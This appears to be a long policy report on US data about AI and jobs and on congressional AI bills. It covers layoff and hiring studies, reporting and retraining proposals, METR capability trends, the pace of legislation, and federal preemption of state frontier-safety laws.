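Slower hiring is easier to see in white-collar work. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The two groups say employers never hired most of the missing workers. But the estimate assumes that growth would have continued at that pace without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates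 and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Most workplaces also still do not use AI. According to Census Bureau survey figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of US business establishments use it, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so comparing this figure with older ones would exaggerate the growth.

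### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers ordinarily lay off or fire monthly. Dong and Briggs also estimated that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022.

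Lichtenberg explains why subtracting the layoff count from the construction figure does not show that AI has created jobs on balance. The layoff count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, and the work ends when the building is finished. Few laid-off graphic designers could take jobs as electricians. Goldman's own model had estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs.

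Employers' explanations are weak evidence of what caused a layoff. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers did not fall that sharply in five months. A few large announcements may account for much of the drop, or companies may have found that blaming AI was bad publicity.

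Executives have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. They may overstate it because investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are falling. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a scapegoat, arguing that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in clearing the technology of blame, but his point about timing is fair.

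Even an honest answer can be ambiguous. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly count, says that whether or not AI replaces particular workers, it is replacing "the money for those roles." A company that cuts 500 jobs to pay for data centers could truthfully cite AI as the reason, even though no AI system does the work those people did.

### The dispute over young workers

The most influential study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It analyzes records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

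Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left a gap of about 19% between the more and less exposed groups, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists find no widespread job losses across the economy.

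The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. This difference is the best reason to suspect AI, because high interest rates would not obviously produce it.

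It is doubtful that AI explains the whole gap. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9. Accounting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. A weak market for graduates could therefore explain much of the result. But if AI weakened that market, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

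The ADP data also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says that their findings describe a pattern and cannot establish how much of it AI caused.

Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose, according to the Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving weakness in the job market. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

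Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when they thought workplace use of AI might first be wide enough for an effect to be detected. Using the government's household survey, they compared these graduates' unemployment rate with the rate for graduates of the same age in the previous four summers, and with the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

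This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the earlier summers used for comparison would already include some of that decline. The household survey also has a much smaller sample than the payroll data, and unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, measures some of what unemployment figures don't capture. It scores each college major by how exposed its graduates' usual occupations are to AI. For graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

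These studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has probably slowed, and those who aren't hired often find other work, so the overall unemployment rate changes little. AI is likely one cause of the slowdown, but it could account for most of it or only a small part. How long the slowdown lasts depends heavily on AI's share.

Among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and finding another job takes about five weeks longer, according to Goldman research described in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

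### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have written several bills on AI and jobs, but none has become law. Most would measure job displacement. A few would soften its effects on workers or prepare to do so, and none would slow it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Require quarterly reports from employers | Measure | Introduced November 2025 |
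| Workforce Transparency Act | Collect voluntary data on how people use AI at work | Measure | Introduced April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, workforce title | Add AI's role to layoff notices; improve surveys and forecasts; study aid for displaced workers | Mostly measure | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Investing in American Workers Act | Use the tax code to encourage employers to train workers | Cushion | Introduced December 2025 |
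| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Set up a commission to develop solutions | Prepare a response | Introduced March 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner wrote the strictest of the reporting bills, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Each employer would report how many people it had laid off, how many it had hired, and how many vacated positions it had decided not to fill, counting only cases "substantially due" to AI, as well as how many people it was retraining because of AI.

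The department would publish the data within 60 days of the quarter's end. It would have 180 days after enactment to write rules on which private companies must report. The bill contains no penalty for companies that report late or inaccurately. It went to a Senate committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

The workforce title of the Great American AI Act draft would add to the layoff notices required by the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. That law already makes most employers with at least 100 workers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff generally qualifies if it affects at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the workers at one site, or at least 500 people regardless of the site's size. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the notice would also have to describe the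 AI, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it, and list any retraining the employer had offered, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The notice period would remain 60 days, so the change would not delay any layoff.

The draft would also add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between jobs in at least 15 sensitive occupations. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for such occupations two, four and eight years ahead, and would later have to score their accuracy. DLA Piper notes that the sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had not formally introduced the draft when they released it.

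### What a layoff report would reveal

Pinecrest, an imaginary publicly traded insurer, buys an AI system to process routine claims. Its sales fall in the same quarter. It lays off 120 of the 300 people at its claims office and leaves 60 positions elsewhere empty after people quit. It cancels a plan to create 80 trainee jobs and ends a contract with a call-center company, which then dismisses 200 people. It also hires 15 engineers to run the new system.

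Under the Clarity Act, Pinecrest would report 120 layoffs, 60 unfilled positions and 15 hires. The 80 trainee jobs would not appear, because the bill counts an unfilled position only if someone held it in the previous quarter. The 200 call-center workers would not appear either, because Pinecrest did not employ them. Their own employer might have to report, but it would probably give the loss of a client as the reason. The public would learn of only 180 of the 460 jobs that were lost or never created.

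Pinecrest could even report none of the 120 if its managers decided that falling sales were the main reason for the layoffs, and nobody outside the company could easily prove them wrong.

The WARN notice would cover only the claims office. In it, managers might attribute 70% of the 120 layoffs, or 84 jobs, to AI, but that percentage would be their guess. If Pinecrest had instead laid off 30 people at each of four offices, it would not have had to file a notice. Neither document would show whether the workers found new jobs or took a pay cut.

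The missing trainee jobs are the most serious omission, because the Stanford study suggests that most of the effect comes from reduced hiring. Payroll records and household surveys can show such a decline without asking managers to explain it, but researchers then have to work out the cause.

### Retraining and income support

The Investing in American Workers Act would encourage employers to pay for training that leads to recognized credentials, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). This could help people whose employers want to keep them, but it would do little for people who have already lost a job or graduates who have never had one.

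The Great American AI Act draft proposes only a study of income support. The Labor Department would have 12 months to examine designs for a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program," drawing on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to imports. That program paid for retraining and extended income support, but only after the department had decided that trade contributed to the layoffs. It stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed. Under an AI version, the department would have to make a similar decision, usually with less evidence, since there are no imports to check when a company installs new software.

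Ordinary unemployment insurance mostly avoids this difficulty because a laid-off worker qualifies whether the cause was AI, imports or a recession. But it requires a work history, which excludes most new graduates.

A proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would reach them. In an essay cited by Irwin and Brown, he argues for using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments to people without work. A tax on automation could raise such revenue and would also slow displacement by making automation more expensive, but none of the bills in the table contains one.

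### Objections and replies

Employers can object that quarterly reports are a burden, especially when one decision has several causes. The Clarity Act partly addresses this by letting the Labor Department collect the data through existing surveys and by requiring lighter rules for smaller private companies. The Workforce Transparency Act removes the burden by making participation voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Brynjolfsson of the Stanford study support it. Its data would show how people use AI at work, which payroll records cannot, but the companies that choose to take part may not be typical.

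Unreliable attribution is the harder problem. The Clarity Act does not define "substantially due," so two companies with identical layoffs could in good faith report different numbers. Even consistent reporting might not reveal trends, because the swing in Challenger's figures between May and October suggests that employers' explanations are also unreliable over time. Congress would probably learn more from the survey questions and job-flow data in the Great American AI Act draft than from quarterly reports by employers.

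Some people think any response is premature. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense," according to Fairlie and Wu. Hawley, by contrast, warned when introducing the Clarity Act that experts project unemployment of 10–20% within five years (statement from the Office of Sen. Warner, 2025). A year later, unemployment is 4.0%, lower than when Hawley spoke. That should count against the warning, though four years remain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

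Low unemployment is a good argument against expensive programs today, but not against collecting data or designing a program in advance. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers and finds that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the job losses will come when work is hardest to find, and a 12-month study would need to begin before then.

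## The pace of Congress compared with the pace of AI

None of the bills described so far, whether on jobs or frontier models, has become law. The usual explanation, that technology moves faster than Congress, is partly true. A bill goes through many stages, while the measured abilities of AI models are doubling every few months. But Congress has passed technology laws within weeks when its leaders wanted to.

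### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between technological change and the law the pacing problem, a term the law professor Gary Marchant did much to popularize. In Marchant's account, technologies develop at an accelerating rate while the legal system, if anything, slows down, as legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to update their rules, and court cases drag on. This leaves some technologies with obsolete rules and others with none. Society can respond by slowing the technology or making the law more adaptable, and Congress has AI bills of both types.

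An essay in The Bridge (2018) adds that the gap is widening partly because the public wants new technology, even though many say it makes them uneasy. That still fairly describes how people use AI, but they also want rules. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

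*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a related difficulty, the "dilemma of control." Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. By the time the effects are clear, it is often too embedded in the economy to control easily. Collingridge blamed this rigidity on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale.

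Frontier AI is difficult to regulate because the industry is already hard to redirect, while its newest models are still poorly understood. A quarter of US business establishments already use AI, and companies have committed enormous sums to data centers. Yet each new model can have abilities that nobody has studied. Waiting for better information can make the industry even harder to redirect, and the information may be out of date when it arrives.

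Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later, rather than relying on better forecasting. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets this standard, because officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

### From introduction to a binding rule

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

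A committee that takes up a bill may hold hearings and then a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that these talks, the main Senate negotiations on AI safety, had stalled before reaching a markup. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

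House committees moved faster, approving 11 AI bills over the summer, but as Saxena reported, none had reached the floor by mid-September. The majority party's leaders largely control which bills get a vote there. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation." A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but some Republicans would have to defy the Speaker.

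The House did take up a bill that week that would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described an electricity-cost measure as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election, and called it "relatively toothless."

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the next Congress, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), so they would need at least four Republican votes. This requirement delays many bills, but a law with support in both parties is much harder to undo than an executive order like President Biden's.

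Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. In September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, though he set up the SI Force a few weeks later. Even a bipartisan bill might therefore need changes to win his signature.

After the president signs a bill, an agency often still has to write the rules, and the 180 days the FRONTIER Act allows for this may be optimistic. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. It gave the cybersecurity agency CISA about three and a half years to finish the rules, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline.

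### Where the main bills stand

The table lists the main proposals on frontier AI. The two newest, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, are the strongest and most comprehensive so far, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | September 2025 | Introduced; sponsors pressed leaders for a vote in September 2026 |
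| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | June 2026 | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan, with four colleagues | July 23, 2026 | Referred to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | November 2026 | Published without Obernolte's formal support; the two are still talking |
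| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | July 2026 | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) | September 2026 | Introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) | Week of November 30, 2026 | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Week of November 30, 2026 | Discussion draft |

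A Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but committee votes do not carry over, so the 11 bills that House committees approved would have to start again.

How much expiry sets a bill back depends on the bill's support. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar also wrote, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not, and the bill expired a few weeks later. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and it became law in May. Expiry delayed that bill by a few months, but it is a bigger obstacle for one like the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors have to rebuild their coalition.

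Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next Congress will also have different leaders, and AI has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes the challenger's plan, which includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and asked for a plan ready on the first day. Control of both chambers should make it easier to get a bill through committee and onto the House floor, but it does not give Democrats 60 Senate votes or the president's signature.

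### Overlapping committees and the loss of technical advice

AI affects commerce, national security, employment and energy, so many committees can claim jurisdiction over it. When the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees, the Speaker was left to decide how much time the second would get to consider it. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee's chair led the safety negotiations, and the Banking Committee held the June hearing at which Mark Warner, of the Intelligence Committee, spoke about Mythos. Shared jurisdiction brings in more expertise, but it also gives more chairs a chance to delay a bill or demand changes.

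Several Democrats want a single committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers, while Lieu has privately proposed a select committee for the House. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how best to act quickly.

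A new committee would save time only if it could write bills and send them to the floor. Hickenlooper's version would complement the existing committees, so it might improve senators' understanding but would not remove any of the stages where bills stop. Congress went further in 1946, when it gave a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy power over nuclear legislation in both chambers. That committee could act quickly, but critics came to see it as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

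Congress also has less in-house technical advice than it used to. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees, and stopped funding it in 1995 after Republicans won control of both chambers. Other congressional researchers, mainly at the Government Accountability Office, have taken over some of this work. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage the changes under way.

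The loss of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) probably explains Congress's dependence on outside experts, including AI company employees, better than it explains the delay in regulating AI. OTA's major studies often took more than a year, and members complained that some arrived too late to be useful. A revived OTA would have to work much faster on AI.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, tried to educate senators through private meetings with company executives and other experts. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls doing so much of this work in private a consequential mistake. It kept the public from hearing what companies told senators, which is a good objection in itself. It is doubtful that it also prevented Congress from passing a law, because the public hearings since then have not produced one either.

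### METR's doubling time and the length of a delay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the most widely cited measure of how fast AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

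*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 1.6 times during a 180-day rulemaking, growing roughly threefold. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, by which time the horizon would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase.

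The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the last column of the table shows the result if progress returned to that rate.

| Delay | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act | 0.4 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
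| 180-day rulemaking | 1.6 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months, for most of the SAFE draft | 5 | 32 times | 6 times |
| One two-year Congress | 6.7 | About 100 times | 11 times |

Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. If the faster trend held, the longest horizon would reach about 84 hours after 180 days, or two weeks of full-time human work. After 18 months it would be about 860 hours, or five months of work.

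These are extrapolations, and nobody has tested models on enough tasks of that length to check them. As of January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore more reliable than the figure of 27 hours.

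Equal multiples of task length also do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the finding mainly casts doubt on comparisons with older models.

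A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If these internal figures are a better guide to real work, the last column of the table may be more accurate for practical purposes.

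Even if forecasts of task length are accurate, a model with a horizon 32 times as long will not necessarily be 32 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on what the tasks are, who has access and which safeguards work. Building an online shop may take a person weeks and be harmless, while a skilled attacker might write a damaging exploit in an afternoon. A dangerous ability can also jump ahead of the general trend, as Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws did.

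Because AI changes faster than Congress legislates, lawmakers still have a reason to avoid fixing technical details in a statute. A list of required tests could be out of date before it took effect, while a duty to report incidents would stay useful longer. Hashim and colleagues call time the SAFE draft's biggest problem, although the draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt models in an emergency.

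### When Congress has acted quickly

Drafting does not explain Congress's slow pace on AI. Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. On METR's current trend, the length of tasks AI can complete takes more than twice that long to double. They also made substantial changes, such as cutting the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text. He wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us."

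Congress has sometimes passed a law in less than two months. In March 2024, House members introduced a bill to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. The House passed it eight days later, and Biden signed a version of it 50 days after its introduction, as part of a foreign aid package that gave reluctant senators a reason to vote for it. But President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the ban after taking office in 2025.

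Crises can have the same effect. Solender points to the large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, including $1.2 trillion for infrastructure, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades. Not all of them passed quickly. The gun law passed about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but Congress took two years to fund the semiconductor subsidies that members had proposed in 2020.

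Within two weeks of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, House members had produced the FRONTIER Act and a kill-switch bill. In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that Congress "cannot delay legislating" much longer. By then Congress had several bills to choose from, but the Speaker was unwilling to schedule a vote and Senate negotiators had not agreed on a text.

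## The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws

Anyone drafting a federal AI bill has to decide what happens to existing state laws. Congress can override, or preempt, those laws because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. A federal law can set a floor, leaving states free to require more, or a ceiling, stopping them from going further. Many Republicans and most large AI companies want a ceiling, so that developers follow one national rule instead of as many as 50. Many Democrats, state officials and safety groups would accept a ceiling only in exchange for strong federal protections, and some would reject any ceiling.

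Each side needs the other's votes. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, says that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not also constrain regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, concluded in June that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

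The same dispute stopped a federal privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a California Democrat, objected that it would weaken her state's protections, and the bill never reached the floor.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

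New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois SB 315 has many of the same provisions and adds outside audits.

These laws act as national rules in practice because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. People in Ohio can read a safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California, and the company would gain little by preparing a less careful version of its model for other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their headquarters in California, so they would find it hard to leave the state. But enforcement remains local. Incident reports under SB 53 go to California officials, and Ohio residents must rely on California's attorney general to act on them.

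### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, and so did 17 Republican governors.

Senators turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy Senate rules that limit such bills to budget matters. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. The filibuster cannot explain the defeat, because a budget bill needs only a simple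 majority.

That autumn, supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed. The California Attorney General urged lawmakers to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling." Congress passed the defense bill without a moratorium.

Meanwhile, President Trump acted by executive order. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* described a leaked draft in November, and Trump signed the final version on December 11, 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department's litigation task force, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. The order also directed White House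 advisers to draft a law that would preempt state rules but spare those on child safety.

The order cannot invalidate a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court to do it. One of its main arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs it affects. Companies may do better arguing that disclosure rules violate their freedom of speech.

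The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but an agency's rules can override state law, though only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Congress has not done this for frontier developers.

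The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the order did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in 2026. The order may have discouraged other states, but that is hard to measure. It did not remove the three frontier laws, which House members were still writing bills to override that summer.

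### The June draft and the July clause

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered substantial federal rules in return for preempting state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

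*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In both cases the state could no longer enforce its own version, although its attorney general could enforce the federal one.

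Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but said its sweeping preemption made it worse than no bill.

The FRONTIER Act of July has a narrower clause. The House text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits related to those risks, or report safety incidents. States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own AI purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

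The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or duties that go beyond the federal ones, which would let states keep matching requirements. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the sponsors evidently did not intend the first reading. But courts start with the text, and a short definition would avoid years of litigation.

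Suppose an imaginary state, Jefferson, has a frontier-safety law with seven provisions. The table assumes that courts read the clause as its sponsors intend.

| Provision of Jefferson's law | Result under the July clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks | Overridden | Disclosure is a listed area |
| Developers must hire an outside auditor each year | Overridden | Auditing is a listed area |
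| Developers must report loss of control to the state within 24 hours | Overridden | Incident reporting is a listed area |
| Developers may not punish employees who report dangers | Probably survives | The clause covers disclosure by developers, not by their staff |
| Developers must be able to shut a model down | Unclear | It is not a listed area, but a developer could argue that it interferes with the federal system |
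| Chatbot companies must check users' ages | Survives | The clause exempts protections for minors |
| State agencies may buy only tested AI systems | Survives | The clause exempts state purchasing |

Jefferson would lose the provisions that let its officials and residents learn what developers know. They would eventually get much of this information under federal law instead. Jefferson's attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

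But preemption would take effect on enactment, while developers would have up to a year afterward to publish a federal framework and commission an audit. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises the same timing objection about the licensed auditors, a market that ARI expects to take years to develop. Delaying preemption until the matching federal duty begins would solve this with little loss of uniformity.

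The clause is also broader than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. The ban on state rules covers developers of any AI model, including models below the federal computing threshold. States could not require companies to disclose catastrophic risks from models below that threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it either.

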